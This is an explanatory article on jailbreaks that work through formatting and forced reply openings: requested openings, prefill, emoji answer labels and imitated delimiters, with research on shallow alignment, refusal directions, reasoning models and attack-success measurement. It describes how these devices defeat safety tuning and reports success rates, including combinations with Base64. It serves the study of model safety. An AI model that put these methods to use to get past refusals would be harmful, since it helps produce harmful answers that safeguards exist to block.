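# Jailbreaks that use formatting and forced openings: emoji markers, set first words and imitated delimiters

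## How a chat model reads a prompt and starts its reply

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to answer a request its makers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks hide the request, for instance in a story or a cipher. Others state it plainly and change the format of the prompt or the reply. The user may ask for a reply that begins with set words, write the beginning of the reply, have the model label its answers with emoji, or type text that resembles the marks between one speaker and the next. These techniques can change the answer even though the request stays the same, because a chat model turns the conversation into text and then continues it.

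### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one; punctuation marks and emoji become tokens too. The model does a single job over and over: it takes the sequence so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability as

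P(y_t | x, y_1 ... y_(t−1))

Here x is the request, y_t is the token at position t of the reply, and y_1 to y_(t−1) are the reply tokens before it. The model generates the first token from x alone. From the second token onward, the input also includes the reply so far.

If a user asks "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?", the model might give "The" a probability of 80% as the first token and "Sun" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of others (the numbers are invented). If the software picks "The", the model computes new probabilities for the next token, and "sun" might get 95% and "moon" 3%. Because the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same question can get a differently worded answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

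The formula has no term for who wrote y_1 to y_(t−1). Usually the model did, but the calculation is the same if somebody else did. The same is true of earlier parts of a conversation. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) point out in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that a model of this kind has no memory between requests. The chat program resends the whole conversation each time, so the sender can include text the model never produced and present it as the model's "previous output".

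A sequence of tokens has no speakers, so a chat template is used to represent a conversation. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the publicly available models, describes how this works. A developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The template joins the messages into one sequence and separates them with reserved tokens that serve only to mark structure.

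If the system message asks for short answers, the input for the moon question typically starts with a marker that opens the system message, followed by the words "Answer briefly", a closing marker, a marker that opens the user's message, the question, and another closing marker. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's message. The model generates its first token right after that marker and continues until it produces a closing marker of its own.

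Without that last opening marker, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, though some models, such as Llama, don't need one. Layouts also differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts instruction marks around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B names each speaker's role. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong marks. A chat model therefore relies heavily on these marks to tell who is speaking, although it receives them in the same stream as all the other text.

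Many recent models write out their reasoning before the answer, in a block with its own opening and closing marks. The start of such a model's reply can mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer, so an experiment on "first words" has to specify which.

### Refusals, safety tuning and filters

After its first round of training, a model continues any text, harmful or harmless. Its developers then train it further to hold conversations and to decline harmful requests. The second part is called safety tuning, and a reply that declines a harmful request is called a refusal. One common training method rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer.

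Struppek and colleagues describe safety tuning as training that often gives refusal tokens a high probability immediately after a harmful prompt. This makes a refusal likely but not guaranteed. The outcome also depends heavily on the opening tokens, the first few tokens of the reply. Researchers call alignment shallow when the effect of safety tuning is concentrated in those tokens.

A filter is a separate check on the prompt or the reply, often a classifier model trained for the purpose (a guard model). In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) count such checks among the "guardrails" that developers build around a model. For example, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 runs with safety classifiers, and when a request is declined, the developer receives a code for "refusal" and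 a category.

A refusal by the model and a block by a filter may look the same to the user, but the difference matters when testing defences. A jailbreak can defeat the model's safety tuning and still fail because a filter catches the answer. A test of the complete product will then show a failed attack, but not which layer stopped it. Both layers can also wrongly reject harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

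Of the two layers, only safety tuning can be counted on in an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine, and Struppek and colleagues note that users can then switch off any filters the maker recommends. Results on an open-weight model therefore mostly measure its safety tuning.

Brůna and colleagues follow the programmer Simon Willison in distinguishing jailbreaks from prompt injections, which people often confuse. In a prompt injection, untrusted text, such as a web page that the model has to summarise, ends up next to a trusted prompt, and the model treats that text as instructions. A jailbreak subverts the model's safety tuning. An attacker can use a prompt injection to carry out a jailbreak, but many prompt injections have other aims, and someone who jailbreaks a model from their own chat window does so without injecting text into anyone else's prompt.

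### Four devices

Each of the four devices below has an ordinary, harmless use with chat models, which is part of why jailbreaks that use them are hard to defend against.

| Device | What changes | Harmless example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested opening | The prompt gains an instruction to begin the reply with set words | Asking for an answer that starts with "Dear reader" | Anyone typing in a chat window |
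| Prefill | The caller writes the first tokens of the reply, and the model continues from there | Supplying "The bigger one is" as the start of the answer | A developer whose interface accepts it; anyone running an open-weight model |
| Emoji marker (answer label) | The prompt tells the model to put a tag, often an emoji, before an answer | Asking for a sun emoji in front of the answer | Anyone typing in a chat window |
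| Delimiter imitation | The user's text contains something made to look like a structural mark | Typing a line that resembles the end of a message | Anyone typing in a chat window; someone running an open-weight model can insert the real marks |

In the formula, a requested opening and an answer label change x, the prompt. The model still produces the first token of the reply and may ignore the instruction. A prefill changes y, the reply. The caller fixes the first k tokens, and the model takes them as part of its input and generates from token k+1 onward. Delimiter imitation also changes only x, but it is meant to make part of x pass for something else, such as a system message or a reply that the model has already begun. How well this works depends partly on whether the software that prepares the input turns the typed marks into reserved tokens or leaves them as ordinary text.

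Even a prefill fixes only the first words of the answer. If a caller starts the reply to the moon question with "The moon is", the model can continue with "smaller than the sun". Only experiments can show whether a model recovers in the same way when its reply to a harmful request starts with an unwelcome prefill.

Developers have good reasons to use prefills. In an example from Anthropic's API reference page *Create a Message*, the developer asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and starts the reply with "The best answer is (", so the model has little to add but a letter. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to start the reply with the opening of a Python code block, so that the model writes code straight away. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists a similar option for the model's reasoning.

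Whether developers can use prefill depends on the company, and this has been changing. According to Brůna and colleagues, OpenAI's main interfaces ignore a supplied start and produce a fresh reply. They also found that Google had dropped prefill from one interface to its Gemini 3 models while a second still accepted it, so a company that wants to block prefill has to check every interface. Anthropic supports prefill on some older models but returns an error when a developer tries it on Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. None of these decisions affects open-weight models, because whoever runs the model assembles the token sequence and can end it wherever they like.

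Because of this difference in access, a 90% success rate for a prefill on a downloaded model is not evidence that someone using a chat window could get the same result. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which is mainly about jailbreaks through the prompt, tests prefills separately because they assume a different threat model, meaning a different account of what the attacker controls.

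Role-play and persuasion wrap the request in a story or an argument, ciphers encode it so that it is hard to recognise, and machine-optimised suffixes add a string of tokens that a program found by testing many candidates. People often combine the four devices with these methods, but the devices themselves need neither a disguise nor a search. Giarrusso and colleagues accordingly place the demand for a set opening phrase in a different family from role-play, persuasion and encoding.

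### Attack success rate, and why the number of tries matters

Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, given a stated number of tries and a stated judge. The judge decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and can be a person, a list of phrases to look for, or another model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which a tester collects up to K answers to each of n requests and counts a request as a success if the judge finds at least one answer harmful. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by n.

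Despite its name, then, the figure is a share of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress this point, because it means a tester can raise the rate without improving the attack at all. More tries will do it. If each try on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

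1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose each try independently has a 5% chance of success. The chance that five tries all fail is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one success is 23%. With 115 tries, it rises to 99.7%. Two papers could therefore report very different success rates for the same weak method if they allow different numbers of tries.

The figure of 115 comes from an experiment by Struppek and colleagues, who tried 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants each, on every harmful request. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once without one, so even if prefilling had reached 100% in 115 tries, it would have added only 17 percentage points on this model. The researchers also report a stricter figure, the success rate of the single best kind of prefill with its five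 variants. They compare it with a baseline made by splitting the 115 answers without a prefill into 23 groups of five and taking the best group.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an older comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which a method that varied the sampling settings scored 89% and a machine-optimised suffix scored 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the second had one. Even with a 1% chance of success per try, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed 98% of the time, so the gap between the scores is very weak evidence of which method is stronger.

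Chouldechova and colleagues then tried simply repeating each request on the smaller Llama 2 7B. Earlier researchers had reported a baseline success rate of 31% for this model, with one answer per request. With 50 answers per request at a high temperature, the rate rose to 83%, close to the 88% of the best jailbreak in the earlier work and well above most of the others, which had scored below 60% on this model with about 50 tries. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the comparison is inexact. The 83% also greatly overstates how dangerous the model was, because many of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps).

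The formula assumes that p is the same for every request, which is rarely true. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 5% per try. If each has a 5% chance, 115 tries per request will break nearly all of them, but if five always succeed and 95 never do, the same number of tries will break only those five. The single-try rate is 5% in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar on the Llama 2 models. As they raised the temperature, the single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the rate over 49 tries rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. It is therefore better to measure the baseline than to calculate it, using the same requests, settings, judge and number of tries as the attack and leaving out only the device.

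More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge mistakes 1% of harmless answers for harmful ones. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 69% chance of making at least one over 115 harmless answers to the same request, and the request will then be counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 100 times each. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a model following a detailed scoring guide. One author read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

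## Why the first words of a reply matter to refusal

Most refusals are recognisable from their first two or three words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent harmful requests to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model of similar size opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers argue that the alignment of such models is shallow. If they are right, a technique that changes the opening also removes most of the protection.

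### The case for shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which nobody had trained to refuse, on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of Llama's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's as harmful. The researchers then wrote the first words of each reply and let the model continue. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", only 2.1% of Llama's answers and 1.0% of Gemma's were harmful. When it began with just "I apologize", about 14% of each model's answers were harmful.

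A model learns from ordinary writing that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety tuning can therefore make a model look almost as safe as a fully tuned one just by raising the probability of a few opening tokens.

To find out whether real safety tuning takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models at each position of the same reply. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests. They then fed each answer, token by token, to a base model and to its safety-tuned counterpart, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position k is

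D_k = Σ_v P_tuned(v) · log( P_tuned(v) / P_base(v) )

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and on the first k−1 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens were possible, "I" and "The". If the tuned model gives them 95% and 5% while the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.0 (with natural logarithms).

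In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the tuned model predicts nearly the same continuation as a model without safety tuning. A small average difference could still include a useful chance of switching to a refusal, so this does not prove that the tuned model would go on to write something harmful.

The researchers tested that by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first k tokens of the harmful answers and letting it continue. With no tokens fixed, its rate of harmful answers was near zero. The rate rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, as one would expect if the protection is concentrated there. But the rate then levelled off, and even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the results were not harmful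 in the judge's view. The strongest version of the claim, that safety tuning does nothing beyond the opening, therefore looks wrong for this model.

Some of the best evidence that refusal depends on the first words of a reply comes from fine-tuning that removes it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples, and within six updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In a related experiment, standard training on harmful examples brought the rate to 88.9%, but it ended at only 4.6% when the researchers heavily penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. Teaching the model to refuse even after a harmful start also made it much more resistant to prefills.

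Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found the same weakness in models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. On one common set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% for open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 did better but still refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so their figures measure how often the models returned to refusing and are weaker evidence of how harmful the remaining text was.

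### Why training stops at the opening

Part of the explanation is the training data. People who write example refusals don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Qi and colleagues point out that training by reward has a similar gap, because the model learns from its own replies. Once it almost always starts with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful start, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

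Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on how models learn. When a model trains on an example refusal, its loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. Training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gave the first word of the refusal a probability of 2%, this factor is 0.98. If it gave the tenth word 99%, because the first nine made it obvious, the factor is only 0.01. The model therefore learns very little from the later words of a refusal.

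Their proof covers the ideal case in which p gets arbitrarily close to 1. When they measured p in base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, it rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the push is still half of its maximum, so the effect exists but is too weak to explain by itself why later positions change so little. The effect also concerns the later words of refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues measured the difference between the models on harmful text. For harmful text, the gap in the training data seems the more important cause.

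If training makes alignment shallow, different training should be able to change that, and some evidence suggests it can. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first writes an assessment of the request and then commits to a decision. The divergence due to its safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout the reply on safety data and low on general data. A high divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions at that point. Only testing the model with a harmful start can show whether that change would make it stop.

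### Two models that look alike in an ordinary test

A toy example with two invented models, A and B, shows why developers could miss the problem. Each model starts to comply in 1% of its replies to harmful requests and refuses in the other 99%. Replies that begin with a refusal never turn harmful. The models differ only in what they do after starting to comply.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
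| Starts compliantly | 1% | 1% |
| Continues harmfully after a compliant start | 60% | 5% |
| Harmful answers in an ordinary test | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Harmful answers when the opening is fixed | 60% | 5% |

The ordinary figure is the product of the two rates above it (0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006). In a test of 330 requests with one answer to each, Model A would give about two harmful answers on average, with a 14% chance of giving none, and Model B would most likely give none. The two models would be hard to tell apart in this test, even though Model A gives harmful answers twelve times as often as Model B when the opening is fixed.

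Worse, a developer can improve the ordinary score without fixing the problem. If more training cut Model A's compliant starts from 1% to 0.1%, its ordinary rate would fall to 0.06%, about the same as Model B's, but its rate with a fixed opening would still be 60%. Repeated sampling would reveal more, because with 115 tries per request, the original Model A would give at least one harmful answer to about half of the requests, and Model B to about 6%.

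The example assumes that a model continues an opening in the same way regardless of who wrote it, which may not be true. When a model starts compliantly on its own, the request is often ambiguous, and the answer may be harmless. A fixed opening forces a compliant start on every request, including those the model would have been most likely to refuse. The second rate is therefore better measured with fixed openings than estimated from replies the model began compliantly on its own.

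How often a model starts to comply also depends on the sampling settings. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven recent models refused when the software always picked the most likely token, and sampled new replies at a very high temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Some of these prompts were harmless, so these percentages are not rates of harmful replies. They also note that the first few tokens usually show whether a model is refusing, and their method for preserving refusals relies on this.

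### Refusal as a direction inside the model

The shallow-alignment argument is about a model's outputs, but other researchers have looked for refusal in the computation that produces them. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector, which each layer updates. One can think of the vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activation vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

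r = (mean for harmful instructions) − (mean for harmless instructions)

They did this at every layer and for each chat-template token after the instruction, then kept the one difference that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. This gave a single direction in the space for each model.

When the researchers removed this direction from every activation vector, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. They also made models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction while the models read them. For example, a Gemma model that had previously listed the health benefits of yoga now refused to, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

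This result is unlikely to be a mere correlation, because the behaviour changed in both directions when the researchers intervened. But "a single direction" may be slightly too simple a description. When the researchers built the removal into the model's weights, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The gap was even wider for the 70B version (62.9% against 4.4%), whereas the Qwen models showed hardly any gap. The Llama models could therefore still produce refusals after the direction was removed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also finds a narrow bottleneck at the point of decision, but puts its effective size at 8 to 15 dimensions in four model architectures, which is still tiny compared with the whole space.

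### Safety decisions in the template

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models rely too heavily on the template tokens between the user's message and the reply to judge whether a request is harmful. The paper calls this template-anchored safety alignment.

To predict the next token, a model draws information from earlier positions, and components called attention heads determine how much weight each position gets. In a study of six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, harmful requests shifted attention away from the instruction and towards the template. For instance, one head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

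Attention alone doesn't show what a model's decision depends on, so Leong and colleagues swapped information between runs. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information its attention heads took from the template with what they took during a harmless request. They measured the effect with a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal state whether it is about to comply. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with 98.7% accuracy on average. Swapping the template information in a few important heads moved the models strongly towards compliance, while swapping information from the instruction had far less effect in most models.

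The models still use the instruction, but they can do so through the template tokens, which come after it and have already gathered information from it. By the end of the template, a model can use that summary instead of going back to the original words. This is a weakness because refusal then depends on the summary. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful jailbreaks kept the signal of harmfulness low, while in failed ones it rose in the middle layers until it matched that of a plain harmful request.

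Zhang and colleagues found more evidence for this when they inserted the marks that open an assistant message into the middle of a reply. A simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy from the model's internal state at those marks. It did consistently worse when it used the state at the last word of the reply. So a model writing a harmful answer after a prefill may still carry the information that the answer is harmful, but that information has too little influence on the next word.

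Recognising harm and deciding to refuse may be separate steps. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examines a medical model with a method that turns its internal states into text. While the model was still reading, signs of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, all six harmful requests it went on to answer, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an intention to refuse appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14 refused requests, but for all 14 once the model was writing. With so few cases this is suggestive at best, but it gives some reason to doubt that the model has decided whether to refuse by the end of the template.

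### Where the three accounts disagree

For ordinary chat models, the accounts overlap considerably. Arditi and colleagues extracted their refusal direction from the same template tokens that Leong and colleagues examined. Both results are consistent with the model computing whether to refuse at those tokens and then expressing the result in the first tokens of its reply.

The effect of a prefill is hard to explain if the verdict in the template governs the whole reply. A prefill comes after the template and leaves everything the model computed there unchanged, yet five words of prefill raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from near zero to 42.1%. Either the verdict acts mainly on the first few tokens, as in the shallow-alignment account, or the text of the reply soon outweighs it. In Leong and colleagues' swap, by contrast, the reply has no prefill, and the model complies because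 its verdict has changed.

The accounts also suggest different remedies. If safety tuning never reached the later positions, more training at those positions should fix the problem. If refusal depends on one direction, such training may help against prefills but not against someone who can edit the model and remove that direction at every position. And if models rely too heavily on the template, checking for harm elsewhere as well should help. Leong and colleagues tried this by monitoring the reply with their probe and strengthening the harm signal whenever it crossed a threshold. For a Gemma model, the success rate of one automated jailbreak fell from 94.3% to 11.9%.

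Spreading refusal more widely through a model's layers may not make the model harder to jailbreak. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse: imitating example replies, imitating replies that begin with reasoning about safety, and comparing preferred with rejected replies. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, training with reasoning spread the refusal signal gradually across the layers, while the other two methods produced a peak in the middle layers. Yet on one set of jailbreak prompts, the Llama model trained on comparisons gave harmful answers to 1.2%, against 6.7% for the one trained with reasoning and 34.3% for the one trained by plain imitation. These attacks worked through the prompt, not through a prefill, and the comparison method used a somewhat different set of training examples.

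### Models that reason before they answer

All three accounts come from models that start their answer straight after the template. Whether a reasoning model refuses could be determined before its written reasoning, during it, or at the switch to the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested this on four open-weight models. Three learned to reason by distillation, or training on text written by a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules.

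The researchers used 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each one, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. A judge scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the model decides whether to refuse before it starts to reason, scores for answers that share the same reasoning should vary about as much as scores for answers that don't. If the reasoning determines whether it refuses, answers that share it should get matching scores.

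Answers to the same prompt had more similar scores when they shared the same reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation of the scores for a prompt was 0.212 across all its answers and 0.108 among answers with the same reasoning. It fell by a similar amount in the other DeepSeek model (0.230 to 0.118) and by less in Qwen3-8B (0.105 to 0.065). In GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome was nearly certain once the reasoning was complete.

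These averages somewhat exaggerate the effect. If a model refuses in 24 of 25 answers and complies in one by chance, the standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. When the answers are split into five groups of five, the average standard deviation within a group is only 0.08, even though the reasoning had no influence. Individual prompts are stronger evidence. For one request about identity theft, the first DeepSeek model wrote five pieces of reasoning. Two led to full compliance in every answer and the other three to refusal in every answer, a split that chance would almost never produce.

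Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, using 32 such prompts for each of two models. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. In the DeepSeek model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the other DeepSeek model, which had the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

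The distilled model therefore also has a form of shallow alignment, but its sensitive point is the start of the reasoning rather than the start of the answer. The researchers suspect that distillation teaches a model to imitate how deliberation looks without fully learning to deliberate. They can't be sure, because GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had different safety training. The 32 prompts are also ones where the reasoning clearly affected the outcome, and on many others the models refused every time. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) likewise reports that safety decisions often form early in the reasoning, and warns that the rest may only justify a decision already made.

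The first token is a weaker sign of whether the model will refuse in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), the reasoning tends to open with an agreeable word such as "Okay" or "Alright", and the deep layers suppress refusal words at that point whether or not the model goes on to refuse. A test that treats an agreeable first word as compliance would therefore count some refusals as compliance.

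Removing the single refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply more often, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning, and their scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems to depend partly on the written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They reversed 39% of its refusals when they kept its original reasoning, 70% when they deleted the reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the intervention. When they switched the intervention off but kept the new reasoning, about half of that last effect remained.

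*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that refusal is decided early. It tracked a "refusal score" through the reasoning of several models, including the DeepSeek models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. In poorly aligned models the score climbed, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close it, just before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. This suggests that the poorly aligned models were on course to refuse until almost the end of their reasoning.

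However, the score may reflect whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model intends to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. If so, the score could stay high even after the first sentence had settled the outcome, since a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. The closing tokens still matter, because switching off about 3% of the attention heads, chosen for lowering the score there, brought attack success rates below 10%. An early sentence can make compliance likely, but the model may still need those heads at the end to comply.

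## Asking the model to begin with set words

A requested opening asks the model to begin its reply with set words, which is the simplest way to influence how the reply starts. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the technique as "prefix injection" in *Jailbroken* and tested it on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Despite the name, the model still has to write the opening itself.

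Wei and colleagues also described two closely related techniques. Refusal suppression prompts forbid common features of refusals, such as apologies, disclaimers and certain common words. Style injection prompts require a style that would make a standard refusal awkward, such as using only short words. Both techniques make the usual opening of a refusal less likely without specifying the first words of the reply.

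### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues attribute these jailbreaks to what they call competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing would go against the model's training to predict text or follow instructions.

A harmless case works the same way, with a tutor's rule in place of safety tuning. Suppose a school sets up a maths tutor and tells the model not to give final answers. A student asks for 17 × 24 and adds that the reply must begin with "The answer is". The model has been trained to follow harmless instructions, and starting with three ordinary words is one. After those words, the most likely next token is a number, because in the text the model learned from, "The answer is" usually comes before an answer. The model could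 still write "The answer is something you can work out yourself", but that continuation is much rarer.

The device therefore has to work twice, and a simple formula shows why this matters:

P(answer) = a·c + (1 − a)·d

Here a is the chance that the model writes the requested opening, c is the chance that it answers after writing it, and d is the chance that it answers without it. Suppose the tutor writes the requested opening in 30% of its replies (a = 0.3), gives the answer in 90% of those (c = 0.9), and gives it in 2% of the rest (d = 0.02). The student then gets the answer about 28% of the time. If the tutor learns to ignore such instructions and a falls to 2%, the student gets the answer only about 4% of the time, even though c has not changed. Someone who can write the opening directly sets a to 1 and gets the answer 90% of the time.

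Refusal suppression acts on the first token. Suppose the usual refusal words have a 95% chance of coming first and all other words share the remaining 5% (these numbers are invented too). If a ban makes the refusal words 50 times less likely relative to the rest, the other words come first about 72% of the time. The ban can work by weakening the usual refusal, without making the harmful answer more attractive, because the model tends to continue what it has started. Some of the other words can also begin a refusal, so 72% is an upper limit on compliance in this example.

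Wei and colleagues contrast competing objectives with mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities that its safety tuning never covered. This can happen because the first round of training uses a far broader range of text than safety tuning does. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, but its safety tuning had probably included few or no such requests, so it sometimes answered ones that it would have refused in plain English. The model may not have learned that the rule applies to these requests, so its goals need not conflict.

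The two explanations are hard to separate for style injection. A demand for JSON, a data format that programs use, makes an ordinary refusal awkward, which fits competing objectives. It also makes the reply unlike most safety-tuning examples, and Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats under mismatched generalisation. They could not inspect the inside of either company's models, so they could only test their explanations indirectly, by changing the prompts.

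### The results from 2023

The researchers tried 30 kinds of prompt on 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety testing. Each model gave one answer per prompt at temperature 0, which means it always picked the most likely token. They read every answer and labelled it a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the request, or unclear. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

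| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Requested opening | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with a plain greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Style injection: short words | 22% | 25% |
| Style injection: JSON | 34% | 9% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Requested opening, refusal suppression and Base64 | 56% | 66% |
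| The same three plus style injection | 69% | 84% |
| The same four plus imitation of website content | 94% | 81% |

The greeting and the reversed rules are controls. If the greeting had worked as well as the other opening, the cause might have been the longer prompt or the extra instruction. On GPT-4 the greeting did much worse, which suggests that the opening has to lead towards an answer. But the other opening worked on seven of 32 requests (22%) and the greeting on two (6%), a difference of only five requests. The reversed rules are a less neutral control, because they encouraged the model to apologise. Refusal suppression is more fairly compared with the plain request. It worked on eight requests, while the plain request worked on one.

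Tests with Base64 also support the idea that the opening matters. GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests when only the request was in Base64, 6% when only the reply had to be, and 34% when both were. For Claude the figures were 0%, 3% and 38%. The first tokens of an encoded reply do not look like the start of a normal refusal. Wei and colleagues infer that the model's refusals depend partly on the text it has written so far, and a requested opening exploits the same dependence.

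The combinations were far more successful, but every one also included Base64, so they are weak evidence about how much the requested opening contributed. If the three devices succeeded independently, trying each in a separate prompt would have broken about 61% of the requests on GPT-4, close to the 56% broken by the single prompt that combined them. On Claude the same calculation gives 48%, but the combined prompt broke 66%, so the devices may have reinforced each other. The requested opening never worked alone on Claude, and every combination included it, so its contribution there is unknown.

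With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, style injection with short words got harmful answers to 69% of the requests, against 3% for plain requests. The combinations failed because the model could not decode Base64. With GPT-4 and Claude, the strongest combinations were also effective on 317 new requests that GPT-4 had written and that both models refused in plain form. The largest combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

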